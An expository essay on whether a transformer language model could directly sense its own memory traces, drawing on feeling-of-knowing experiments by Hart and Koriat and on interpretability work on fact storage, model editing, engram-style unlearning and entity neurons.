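# What a memory trace is in a transformer, and whether direct access to it is well defined

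## How people judge what they know, and how a transformer stores facts

A memory trace is the lasting change left by learning that makes it possible to recall a particular item later. Neuroscientists call its physical form an engram. Since the 1960s, psychologists have disagreed about whether people can sense a trace without recalling what it holds. People who cannot recall a name often feel sure they know it, and they are right more often than chance would predict. According to the theory of direct access, this feeling comes from detecting the trace itself. Opponents of the theory think people infer what they know from cues, such as how familiar the question sounds or how many fragments of an answer come to mind.

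The same question arises for transformers, the neural networks behind present-day language models. A transformer that completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German" must carry some lasting effect of its training that makes the answer possible, so in that sense it has a trace. But it has no list of facts to consult, and the numbers that store its facts do nothing until it processes text. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for a transformer to detect a trace directly, or whether the phrase means anything in this case. Few authors have addressed this exact question, and most of the evidence comes from research with other aims.

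### Hart's method and the theory of direct access

The experimental work begins with Hart (1965), who tested two small groups, of 22 and 16 people, in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. In his method, people first try to answer general-knowledge questions. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) gives the example "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" When people can't recall the answer, they predict whether they would recognise it on seeing it. This prediction is the feeling of knowing. A multiple-choice test then checks the prediction; in the example, the options are Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Hart found the predictions fairly accurate, and dozens of later experiments also found them reliably better than chance but well short of perfect.

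Some of the shortfall comes from the test itself, because a person can pick the right answer by guessing or by ruling out the other planets. So Nelson and colleagues added a test with no options. They flashed the answer on a screen, a few thousandths of a second longer each time, until the person could read it. Among their 32 students, the feeling of knowing had a gamma correlation of .29 with recognition and −.16 with the number of flashes needed. (Gamma is a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation.) A stronger feeling went with fewer flashes, a small effect that skill at multiple choice cannot produce.

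Hart's explanation was that memory includes a monitor that checks whether an item is in store before any search begins. If it is not, the person saves the effort of looking. Everyday experience gives this some support. *Our knowledge of our own knowledge* (Koriat, 1995) remarks that people asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents reply at once that they have no idea, and do not seem to search first.

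Hart also proposed a version based on strength, which Nelson and colleagues describe with two thresholds. Let s be the strength of the association between a question and its answer. If s is above a threshold R, the person recalls the answer. If s is between R and a lower threshold F, he fails to recall the answer but feels that he knows it. If s is below F, he feels that he doesn't know it. This simple scheme explains why the feeling should be accurate. Its weakness, as Nelson and colleagues point out, is that s is hypothetical. We can measure it in a person only through the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

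The direct-access theory holds that a monitor can tell that an item is in memory without retrieving it, which seems to require a small person inside the head who already knows the answer. *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge* (Koriat, 1994) argues against direct access but gives the best defence of it on this point, using the example of a computer disk. A disk has a directory, a file that lists the names and addresses of the other files. When asked for a file, the computer checks the directory first, and if the name is missing it returns "File not found" without reading the other files. A monitor could work the same way, with no small person needed, but memory would have to contain something like a directory that is separate from the stored items and updated as they change.

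Koriat also gives an example from his own experience. At a conference he could not recall the author of a book on thinking, though he felt strongly all day that he knew the name. He was quite sure that it contained a W and an N, and less sure of an S. A friend suggested Wason. That was wrong, but Koriat realized that his letters had come from that name, put them aside, and after a while retrieved the right one, McKellar, which contains none of the three. On the theory of direct access, his monitor had been detecting McKellar in memory all along, even while his search was turning up letters from Wason. Alternatively, perhaps the letters from Wason produced the feeling, and it was correct by luck.

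### Familiar questions and fragments of answers

An accurate feeling is consistent with both of these readings, since a sensible inference would be accurate too. A case in which the cue and the trace would lead to different judgments can distinguish them.

One rival theory, cue familiarity, holds that people judge whether they can answer a question by how familiar its subject and wording are. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, had people learn pairs of words, with the first word later serving as the cue for the second. They made half of the cues more familiar by having people rate them for pleasantness beforehand. Separately, they strengthened memory for some of the answers by having people generate them instead of only reading them. Generating the answers improved recall but didn't change the feeling of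 knowing, whereas familiar cues raised that feeling without improving recall. This is hard to explain if the feeling comes from inspecting the trace of the answer. In a third experiment, however, which used general-information questions, exposure to the answer also raised the feeling of knowing, and Schwartz and Metcalfe ran a fourth to remedy difficulties in the third.

Evidence from response speed supports the same conclusion. When Reder urged people to judge quickly, as in a game show, they could say whether they knew an answer sooner than they could give it. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, concluded that this early feeling came from familiarity with the terms of the question, not from partly retrieving the answer.

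Koriat's own theory, accessibility, is that people judge whether they know something by what comes to mind when they try to retrieve it, such as a letter, a sound, or a fact about the person whose name they want. The more that comes to mind and the more easily it comes, the stronger the feeling of knowing, whether or not any of it is correct. People cannot check these fragments against the memory trace because they have access only to the fragments.

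Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, tested this with material unfamiliar to everyone. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each one, they named the ink colours of printed words for 18 seconds, to prevent rehearsal, and then reported as many letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but a single wrong letter lost all the points for that trial, to discourage guessing. They then rated their chances of picking the string out of eight options, from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it.

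The feeling of knowing climbed steeply with the number of letters reported. Ratings averaged 17.9 when students reported no letters, 20.8 for one, 40.1 for two, 63.7 for three and 87.6 for four. Among trials with the same number of correct letters, each extra wrong letter raised the feeling in 19 of 20 comparisons, while recognition mostly fell. On two trials a student reported four letters that were all wrong, and the ratings averaged 90. Both times the string was the one from the trial before, so these students had a good trace of the wrong item and felt just as people do when they have a good trace of the right one.

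The feeling is usually accurate, even though wrong letters count as much as right ones, because wrong letters are rare. In this experiment 88.8% of all reported letters were correct, so the number of letters was a good guide to how well a student knew the string. When most of what people recall is correct, they can judge what they know by how much they recall, without checking whether it is correct.

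The feeling of knowing should therefore be unreliable on questions that tend to bring wrong answers to mind. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, looked for such questions in a set of 95 general-knowledge questions, many of them deceptive. For each question, he measured how many of his 36 students offered an answer and what share of those answers was right. Fourteen students named a first Roman emperor, but none gave the correct answer, Augustus. Only six offered an original surname for Bob Dylan, and all six were right.

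Students who gave a wrong answer rated their chances of recognising the right one at 84.2% on average, closer to the 94.8% of those who answered correctly than to the 59.1% of those who gave no answer. For the 52 questions that mostly drew right answers, the feeling of knowing predicted recognition well, with a gamma of .69. For the 37 deceptive questions, which mostly drew wrong answers, it had almost no relation to recognition, with a gamma of −.05. When students felt surest about a deceptive question, their ratings averaged 94.3%, but they picked the right answer out of four only 30.5% of the time.

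Because these students may have searched for an answer before rating, and Hart's monitor operates before the search, Koriat's second experiment tried to collect ratings without a search. Thirty new students heard each question and had five seconds to give a rating, with instructions not to search. Ratings were nearly the same for deceptive questions (76.4%) and straightforward ones (76.1%), though later recognition, now between two options, was 43.9% for the deceptive questions and 73.3% for the straightforward ones. Questions that few people could answer at all, right or wrong, got ratings of 58.7%. Gamma was .31 for the straightforward questions but now negative, at −.18, for the deceptive ones, where people tended to recognize the answer less often when they felt more strongly that they knew it.

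This is hard to reconcile with a monitor that detects the correct answer, but it is weaker evidence against cue familiarity. Koriat argues that if quick judgments rested only on the terms of the question, the correctness of other people's answers should not predict how accurate the judgments are. But someone who has heard a lot about Australia may also be more likely to mistake Sydney for its capital, so familiarity could still explain the result. The letter strings are better evidence for accessibility because the question was identical on every trial.

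These results don't fully rule out direct access. Correct answers got ratings about ten points higher than wrong ones, and Koriat concedes that this could be a sign of access to the trace. He explains the difference by suggesting that correct answers come to mind faster and that people rely on that speed when rating them.

Experimenters who follow Hart usually ask for a feeling of knowing only after a failure, and they count a wrong answer as a failure. Suppose a person is asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain. If she says "Andorra", the experimenter moves on. If she says "Liechtenstein", he asks whether she would recognize the answer if she saw it. Koriat objects that this makes sense only if she can already tell the two cases apart, since she thinks she has answered the question both times. In his own experiments he asked for the judgment on every trial. Anyone who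 sorts a language model's questions by whether it answered them correctly, and then looks for a signal of knowing, faces the same choice.

### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "direct access" covers more than one idea, and psychologists have not always drawn its boundary in the same place. Nelson and colleagues list partial recall of a word among the trace-access mechanisms. They even include the case where a question about the capital of Australia calls up Sydney. For Koriat, fragments and wrong candidates are products of retrieval, and a judgment that rests on them is the opposite of direct. It is better to take apart what Hart's theory asserts:

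- The judgment responds to the trace itself. Strengthen or remove the trace, leave everything else alone, and the judgment changes.
- The judgment does not need retrieval. The person can make it before an attempt to recall the answer, or without one.
- The judgment is not an inference from properties of the cue. A familiar question with no stored answer behind it should not produce a feeling of knowing.

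Any of these could hold without the others. On the cue-familiarity account, for instance, the judgment can come before retrieval, as it can on Hart's account. Koriat himself notes this similarity. But on the cue-familiarity account, the judgment has nothing to do with the trace of the answer. So a fast judgment is evidence for direct access only if one can also show that it varies with the trace.

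On the accessibility account, people cannot judge what they know without retrieving something. In Koriat's model, a stronger memory yields more letters, and a larger share of correct ones, so the judgment rises with the strength of the trace, but only through what is retrieved. Nelson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that fits this. The feeling of knowing did not predict recognition for items that people had learned until they got them right once, but the correlation was .40 for items learned until they got them right four times. Hart would also have expected accuracy to improve with learning. Both theories therefore allow for a correlation between the judgment and the trace, but they explain it differently.

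It is hard to tell how people judge what they know, because nobody can inspect their stored memories directly. With a transformer, researchers can inspect every number, change a few of them, and run the same question again.

### One question through a transformer

Given the text "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a transformer first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rare surname may take two or three. The network then looks up a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of numbers long. These lists, one for each position in the text, pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they depend on the sentence. The layers compute them using weights, which are numbers that are fixed by training and stay the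 same from one sentence to the next.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of many heads, which work in parallel. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. To update position i, the head compares the query there, q, with the key k at each position j up to and including i, and gives position j a share proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the length of the lists. It then adds up the values, weighted by those shares. The position of "is", at the end of the sentence, can therefore take in information from "Merkel" or "tongue". Information flows only forward in the sentence, so "Merkel" can draw on "tongue", which comes earlier, but not on "is".

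The second part, the MLP layer, handles each position separately. It multiplies the list x at that position by a large weight matrix W₁, applies a simple function f that suppresses some of the numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂, so it adds W₂f(W₁x). Many researchers believe that these matrices store much of a network's factual knowledge.

After the last layer, the network turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. If the network predicts correctly, "German" gets the highest probability. One run from text to prediction is called a forward pass.

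The usual account of how a transformer recalls a fact about Angela Merkel, such as her mother tongue, comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which blocked attention between chosen positions at chosen layers to see when the prediction broke down. In outline, attention in the early layers combines "Angela" with the pieces of "Merkel" at the last token of the name. MLP layers then add many attributes at that position, not only the one in question. For Merkel these might include Germany, politics, chemistry and the chancellorship. Meanwhile, information about the relation, "mother tongue", reaches the final position. In later layers, attention heads there use it to select the matching attribute from the name's last token and carry it to the output.

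Besides moving information, many attention heads store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so even on this account the fact about Merkel is not stored in the MLP layers alone.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that some heads attend to the relation and hardly at all to the name. It counts a head as one of these if the relation tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the name tokens to what the head adds directly to the output scores. Given "mother tongue", such a head would raise the scores of many languages together, and would do much the same for Merkel as for anyone else. That is why a network's top candidates include wrong answers of the right kind. The study's preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the name in larger models, so the finding may apply less to today's systems. The effect still resembles Koriat's wrong letters, because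 the wording of the question activates plausible candidates whether or not the network holds anything about the person. A judgment based only on the amount of activation would mistake those candidates for knowledge.

### What could count as the trace

If a memory trace is a lasting change that learning leaves behind, the weights are the obvious candidate. Training changed them, they persist, and without the change the model would not output "German". It is harder to say which weights hold the trace of a particular fact, because the model uses the same matrices for facts about Merkel and Mozart and for the rules of French spelling. Researchers dispute whether any part of these matrices is specific to one fact.

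Activations last only while the network processes the text, so they look more like recollection than memory. But some are hard to classify, such as those at the last token of "Merkel" after the MLP layers have added Germany and other attributes, but before any attention head has selected one. They could be a trace that has just become readable or the first product of retrieval.

A transformer also stores context. As it processes a text, it normally keeps the keys and values from every position, so that later tokens can attend to earlier ones without recomputing them. Suppose a user writes that Ilse Brandt, an invented person, grew up speaking Frisian, and two pages later asks for her mother tongue. Training left nothing about her in the weights, so the network relies on the stored keys and values to answer, and these last only as long as the conversation. They fit the definition of a trace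 fairly well for this kind of fact, and we can even identify the positions where the fact came in. For Merkel, whose language the network learned in training, the keys and values contain only what the current pass has already retrieved from the weights.

Each part of Hart's theory is hard to apply to a transformer. Testing whether a judgment responds to the trace requires knowing what the trace of a single fact is. The requirement that the judgment not depend on retrieval is even harder to meet. The network has no separate directory of the facts it stores, and its weights have an effect only when they act on an input, so any signal it produces about whether it knows Merkel must come from running her name through the same layers that retrieve her attributes. A researcher can examine the weights without running the network, but this doesn't give the network itself access to them.

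Perhaps "retrieval" should mean only the last step, when the model selects an answer at the end of the sentence. A signal at the position of the name could then come before retrieval, so direct access would be possible. If loading the attributes already counts as retrieval, there is little or no earlier processing in which direct access could occur. Hart's method doesn't help us choose between these definitions, because it starts from a failure to recall, and a forward pass never fails in that way, since it always ends with a score for every token.

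As for inference from the cue, the network computes everything about Merkel from the words in the prompt and the weights together. A "known" signal might reflect the stored fact about her language, or only that her name appeared often in training. Observation will rarely separate the two, because both are present for famous people.

Koriat wrote in 1993 that his single-process view suits connectionist models, the ancestors of today's networks, better than it suits a filing-cabinet model of memory, because in connectionist models the content of the cue itself leads to the memory, without a separate catalogue. That makes accessibility the natural theory to start from for a transformer, but doesn't show that it is true of one. A network without a catalogue might still compute, somewhere in its early layers, a signal that depends only on whether a particular fact is stored.

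## The view that each fact has its own trace in the weights

A network can detect the trace of a particular fact only if that fact has its own trace, distinct enough from everything else in the weights to be picked out. The best evidence for such traces comes from researchers who changed a chosen part of a network and saw one piece of knowledge change while the rest stayed much the same. Most of them wanted to edit or erase what a model knows, not to study memory in the psychologist's sense. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, come closest to studying memory in that sense, because they take their definition of a trace from neuroscience.

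### Keys and values in the MLP layer

An MLP layer computes W₂f(W₁x), which can be rewritten to look like a memory. If the i-th row of W₁ is called the key kᵢ and the i-th column of W₂ the value vᵢ, the layer's output is the sum of f(kᵢ·x)vᵢ over all i. The better the input x matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds. Each key-value pair is a neuron, or cell, and a layer has thousands of them. These keys and values are weights, so they stay the same from one text to the next, unlike the keys and values in attention, which the network computes anew for each text.

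*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examined what activates the keys in a 16-layer model with 4,096 cells per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers drew ten keys at random from each layer and found the 25 sentence openings in the training text that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and 3.6 on average. One key in the first layer matched text ending in the word "substitutes". A key in layer 13 matched text that breaks off partway through a range of times, and one in layer 16 matched text about television shows.

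The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each one into a ranking of possible next words, and checked whether the top word was the one that had followed the key's best match in the training text. The two words almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5% of cells, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority. Cells are also rarely active alone. A typical text activates between 10% and 50% of the cells in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from every cell's top word.

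So the MLP layer is a memory in a loose sense, because an input that matches a key retrieves something learned in training. But a key for television shows is not a fact about any particular show, and these results give no reason to think that each cell holds one fact. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value reading, and its title compares the cells' interpretability with that of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into interpretable parts.

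### Rewriting a single fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where single facts take effect in a model. They ran the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all the activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of the landmark's name, which tended to stop it from predicting "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the saved activations at one position and one layer, to measure how much the prediction recovered.

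Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring an MLP layer's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's contribution recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the network processes the end of the subject's name.

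They then tried to write a new fact into one of those layers, and for this they used a different idea of a key. For Geva and colleagues a key belongs to one cell. Meng and colleagues take the key to be the whole list f(W₁x), a pattern across all the cells of the layer, and treat W₂ as a linear associative memory, a matrix that returns roughly the right value when it multiplies a key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they compute a key k\* by averaging that list over many short texts that end in "Space Needle". They then search for a value v\* that makes the network answer "Paris" when they substitute it for the layer's output, while changing as little as possible what the network predicts after "Space Needle is a". The last step changes the matrix:

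Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here W is the matrix W₂ before the edit and Ŵ is the matrix after it. Λ is the difference between the desired output and the current one, scaled so that Ŵ returns exactly v\* for k\*. C is a table of how the keys of ordinary text are distributed, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse turns the change away from the directions most common among other keys, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible.

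On a test set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. Ordinary training on one layer did almost as well (99.6%), so this result does little to distinguish the method. But on a harder set of false facts, Meng and colleagues report that their edits carried over to new wordings without changing answers about other subjects, whereas earlier methods did only one of these.

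ICLR Blogposts' *In Search of the Engram in LLMs* interprets this edit as rewriting a memory trace. The formula adds the new value times the key and subtracts the old value times the key, much as a brain might strengthen one connection and weaken another. If an edit can overwrite a single fact and leave the rest alone, one might conclude that the fact was stored in a particular place.

However, Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the fact but doesn't show that it held the fact before. The formula subtracts the layer's current output for the key, Wk\*, whatever the origin of that output. The key also depends only on the subject, not on the question, so the layer's output for "Space Needle" has to serve questions about its height and architect too. This is why Meng and colleagues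 need a safeguard against disturbing the model's other information about the Space Needle.

### Four criteria for an engram

Neuroscientists had a similar problem finding the engram, the physical trace of a memory. Richard Semon introduced the idea early in the twentieth century, as ICLR Blogposts recount, and Karl Lashley spent years looking for one. He trained animals to run mazes and then removed parts of their brains, but he could not find a region that held the memory and concluded that memory is distributed through the brain. Later researchers found particular groups of cells that change during learning, and could bring back the memory by activating those cells artificially. A memory can therefore be spread out and still have a physical trace that an experimenter can distinguish from others.

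Kwon and colleagues ask whether the same is true of a trained network, and take four criteria from this research. Their first example is a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, including cats. A trace of "cat" should have no effect on pictures of anything else (specificity). It should reproduce the internal states that pictures of cats produce in the trained network, not only the final label (reactivation). Adding it to a network that has learned nothing should enable that network to recognise cats (sufficiency), and subtracting it from the trained network should remove that ability (necessity).

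To turn this into algebra they take one weight matrix at a time. Let W be the matrix after training. Run the network on the target inputs, here the pictures of cats, and collect the lists of numbers that arrive at this matrix as the columns of a table X⁺. Do the same with the reference inputs, the pictures from the other nine classes, to get X⁻. They want a matrix W⁺ that responds to the targets as W does and gives nothing for the reference inputs. That means making two quantities small together:

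‖(W⁺ − W)X⁺‖² + ‖W⁺X⁻‖²

The double bars stand for the size of a matrix, so the first term measures how far W⁺ departs from W on the targets, and the second how much it responds to everything else. Setting the derivative to zero gives their estimator:

W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Σ⁺ is X⁺ multiplied by its own transpose, a square table that records which directions the target inputs lie along and how strongly. Σ⁻ is the same table for the reference inputs. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse where one exists and otherwise ignores directions that no input lies along. Everything after W acts as a filter. It leaves a direction unchanged if only cat pictures lie along it, and lets about half through if cat pictures and other pictures lie along it equally.

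Two features of this derivation weaken the link with neuroscience. First, sufficiency and necessity need separate experiments in an animal, and a group of cells can pass one and fail the other. In a single matrix, adding W⁺ to an untrained network (sufficiency) and subtracting it from a trained one (necessity) lead to the same equation, so the two conditions become one. Second, the general form of the estimator begins with ΔW, the change that training made to the matrix, but Kwon and colleagues replace it with W, assuming that the network was in effect a blank slate before training.

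### Two facts in one small matrix

Suppose a layer stores two facts in a 2×2 matrix W. The first fact has the key k₁ = (1, 0) as its cue and the value (1, 0) as its answer. The second has the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 1). The keys overlap, as the cues for two related people might. A simple learning rule starts with W at zero and adds the outer product of each fact's value and key. Written row by row, the first fact adds [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and the second adds [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], so W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]].

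This matrix gives (1, 0.6) for k₁, which is the first answer with some of the second mixed in, and (0.6, 1) for k₂. Each cue's own answer still has the larger component, so the layer has stored both facts.

Now take the first fact as the target and the second as the reference:

- Σ⁺ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]
- Σ⁻ = [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]
- (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)† = [[1, −0.75], [−0.75, 2.125]]
- W⁺ = [[1, −0.75], [0.6, −0.45]]

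W⁺ maps k₁ to (1, 0.6), as W does, and maps k₂ to (0, 0). It therefore meets the criteria exactly, but it differs from the matrix that learning added for the first fact, which was [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. The difference comes from the overlap between the keys, not from the blank-slate assumption, which holds here because the network started from zeros. If k₂ were (0, 1), at right angles to k₁, the estimator would return the matrix that learning added.

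The matrix added during learning fails the test of specificity, since it outputs (0.6, 0) for the other fact's cue. When cues overlap, the lasting change from learning a fact can be a different matrix from the part of the weights that now produces the response to its cue. Kwon and colleagues state that their method identifies a functional part of the finished network and does not reconstruct what learning contributed.

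This affects how the dispute about direct access can be tested. If we remove W⁺ from W, k₁ produces (0, 0). The trace is gone and the cue no longer brings anything up, so Hart's theory and Koriat's both predict that the feeling of knowing will disappear. If we instead remove what learning added to W, k₁ produces (0, 0.6), a fragment of the wrong answer. Koriat's theory then predicts some feeling of knowing, while Hart's predicts none. At least in this small case, an experimenter who deleted the fact with the estimator would have removed the evidence that could distinguish the theories.

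In a real network, what training adds to the weights is well defined in theory. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a matrix by adding an error signal times the input that produced the error. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to express any linear layer trained this way as a sum in which each training example has its own term. But nobody can work out the terms from the sum alone, just as nobody can tell whether a 10 came from 7 + 3 or 6 + 4. The terms also don't correspond to individual facts. A network trained on an article about Angela Merkel learns some grammar and spelling from it along with her mother tongue, and thousands of other texts may mention her.

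Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove that an MLP layer is exactly equal to a sum over stored examples, with one term per example and no need for a record of training. Each term is the output for one example, multiplied by a measure of how similar the present input is to that example, with a correction for how the examples are distributed. This term is Kwon's estimator for W₂, with that example as the target and the others as the reference. The edit by Meng and colleagues uses the same kind of correction, C⁻¹. Three groups with different aims arrived at closely related formulas, so the estimator is hardly an arbitrary choice.

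But the proof only requires inputs varied enough for the correction to exist, whether or not the network learned them. Given sufficiently varied sentences that the network has never seen, the layer would split just as exactly into one term per sentence. So a separate term in such a sum is not evidence of a separate memory.

### Erasing a tenth of a lesson

Kwon and colleagues tested their estimator on several networks that process images. When they removed one of 100 classes, accuracy on closely related classes fell by 0.80 percentage points on average, and accuracy on unrelated classes hardly changed. In a network that reconstructs faces, they could add glasses to a face or remove them by adding or subtracting the corresponding W⁺.

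The harder test used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with 1.24 billion weights. The researchers trained it further on TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious material, so that they knew what it had learned and from which texts. Then they tried to erase a tenth of that material as a block, rather than a single fact. Using this tenth as the target and the rest as the reference, they computed W⁺ for the weight matrices throughout the network. They then subtracted W⁺, more strongly where it was large compared with W.

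The scores below run from 0 to 1. Forgetting measures how completely the model loses the block. Utility measures how well it keeps its other abilities. Privacy measures how hard it is to tell the model's scores on the erased text from those of a model never trained on that text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three. Exact memorization measures how much of the erased text the model still reproduces word for word, so lower is better.

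| Method | Overall | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Exact memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues' estimator | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.028 |
| AltPO (iterative) | 0.955 | 0.925 | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.095 |
| SimNPO (iterative) | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.971 | 0.923 | 0.104 |
| UCE (one step) | 0.659 | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.418 | 0.135 |
| Task arithmetic (one step) | 0.584 | 0.900 | 0.678 | 0.392 | 0.128 |

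The estimator removes verbatim answers better than any of these other methods. Overall, it performs better than the other one-step methods but worse than the best iterative ones, which train the model to forget over many passes through the data. Kwon and colleagues describe this as trading accuracy for speed, since their method takes about two minutes and roughly a thirtieth of the computation.

That is fair if the aim is to erase data with little compute. The privacy score matters more for deciding whether W⁺ is the trace. Necessity, as first defined, means that removing the trace should return the network to its state before learning. A score of 0.645 means that the edited model still differs noticeably from one that never learned the block. This may be because the estimator cancels the model's whole response to the target inputs, including any response it had before training on them.

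Because Kwon and colleagues had the model from before and after the extra training, they could also run a usually impossible check by giving the estimator the actual change in the weights instead of the blank-slate version. The overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446, and exact memorization rose from 0.028 to 0.617. They explain that erasing something in one layer alters what reaches the next, so errors build up. They say a proper calculation would have to work through the layers in sequence, which they judged to require too much computation. So the failure doesn't show that the weight changes made by learning have no separable parts. But the successful results come from the blank-slate version, which never separates the extra training from everything the model learned earlier.

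W⁺ was largest relative to W in the matrices that compute attention's queries and keys and in the gate, an extra matrix in Llama's MLP layers that controls how strongly each cell responds. Editing only these matrices worked as well as editing all of them (0.819), while editing all the others left most of the block in place (0.238). The part that Kwon and colleagues could separate lay mostly in the weights that control where attention goes and which cells respond, whereas Meng and colleagues wrote their facts into W₂. This is one of several conflicts between methods for locating knowledge.

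All the Llama tests removed something from the model. Kwon and colleagues did not add a trace to a language model that lacked it, so for language models the claim that a trace is sufficient rests on the algebra.

### Cells for people and places

A more literal version of the view is that some individual neurons each represent one thing. Neuroscientists have long argued about "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that respond to only one person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for such cells in language models, using 200 popular subjects, including people, places, films and bands.

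For each subject, the researchers ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activity of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They compared each neuron's activity with its usual level on 399 unrelated prompts, and chose the neuron whose activity was highest and steadiest across the prompts about that subject. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, the chosen neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the subjects. It was usually the same neuron for misspellings of "Barack Obama", for "FBI" and its full form, and for "Paris" in several scripts. These neurons therefore seem to respond more to a subject's identity than to how its name is written.

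To test whether recall depends on the cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activity by numbers from 1 down to −3. At −3, a score for the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this test, meaning that recall for their own subject fell substantially and the model did not break down generally. The test is harsher than removing the cell, which would mean multiplying by zero. Multiplying by −3 reverses and triples the cell's usual output, and this could disrupt recall even where recall would have survived the cell's removal.

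The second test was whether activating the cell is enough for the model to answer. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activations at X to an average over many subjects. Then they activated the one cell for Obama. They used only the 109 questions the model could answer with the real name in place, meaning that a correct first token was among its top five predictions. Activating the right cell recovered 63.3% of the answers. Activating the cell of a different subject recovered 1.8%, and so did the average alone. Activating five cells instead of one hardly helped.

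The rise from 1.8% to 63.3% with a single cell is striking, but it probably overstates the effect. Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each subject and kept the one that worked best. The largest strength pushed the cell 200 times as far from its average as the name itself would. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed strength would be a fairer test.

The effects are also weaker in the six other models tested. The closest match was a version of the same model further trained to follow instructions, in which 190 of the 200 subjects kept the same cell and 123 cells passed the suppression test. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the cells were again mostly in early layers, but the causal effects were less clean. In OLMo, Llama, Mistral and OpenLLaMA, between 33 and 40 cells passed suppression in each model. Injection then worked for 23 of 37 cells in OLMo, but only 5 of 40 in each of Llama and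 Mistral. Even in OLMo, suppressing a subject's cell also harmed recall about the control subject. Single cells of this kind may therefore be peculiar to some models. The evidence for them also comes only from well-known subjects.

Even if a model does have a cell for Obama, the cell meets only part of the definition of a trace of a fact. Its weights are a lasting product of training, and disrupting it harms recall. But the disruption harms recall of his wife, his birthplace and his party together, so the cell cannot be what distinguishes the memory of one from the memory of another. Yona and colleagues call these cells "access points", which seems right, because disrupting a cell could block recall of facts that are stored elsewhere.

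The cells' position fits this reading. They are in the first few layers, and on the usual account of recall, later layers add most of a subject's attributes. Activating the cell at X apparently triggers those later layers, and the facts must be largely in those layers' weights. Yona and colleagues also tried to change one fact at Obama's site, his wife's name, while keeping six others. For that they had to adjust the site's activations as a whole, not just the one cell, and they report only this case.

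Some cells are shared by more than one subject. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same cell, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and all four passed the suppression test. Koriat argues against direct access, but he used the directory of a computer disk to illustrate how it could work. An entity cell resembles an entry in such a directory because it is a compact sign that the network has information about a subject. But it is a poor guide to whether the network has a particular fact, because the same cell covers everything about Madrid, whether the network has it or not, as well as some facts about the football club.

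### Traces and the inputs that define them

Entity cells and Kwon's traces both depend on inputs that a researcher chooses. Yona and colleagues needed prompts about Obama, and unrelated prompts for comparison, to find Obama's cell. Kwon and colleagues list the need for target and reference data among the limits of their method, but it also limits what "trace" can mean here. In the two-fact example, if W and the target k₁ stay the same but the reference input is (0, 1) instead of k₂, the estimator returns a different trace for the first fact, [[1, 0], [0.6, 0]].

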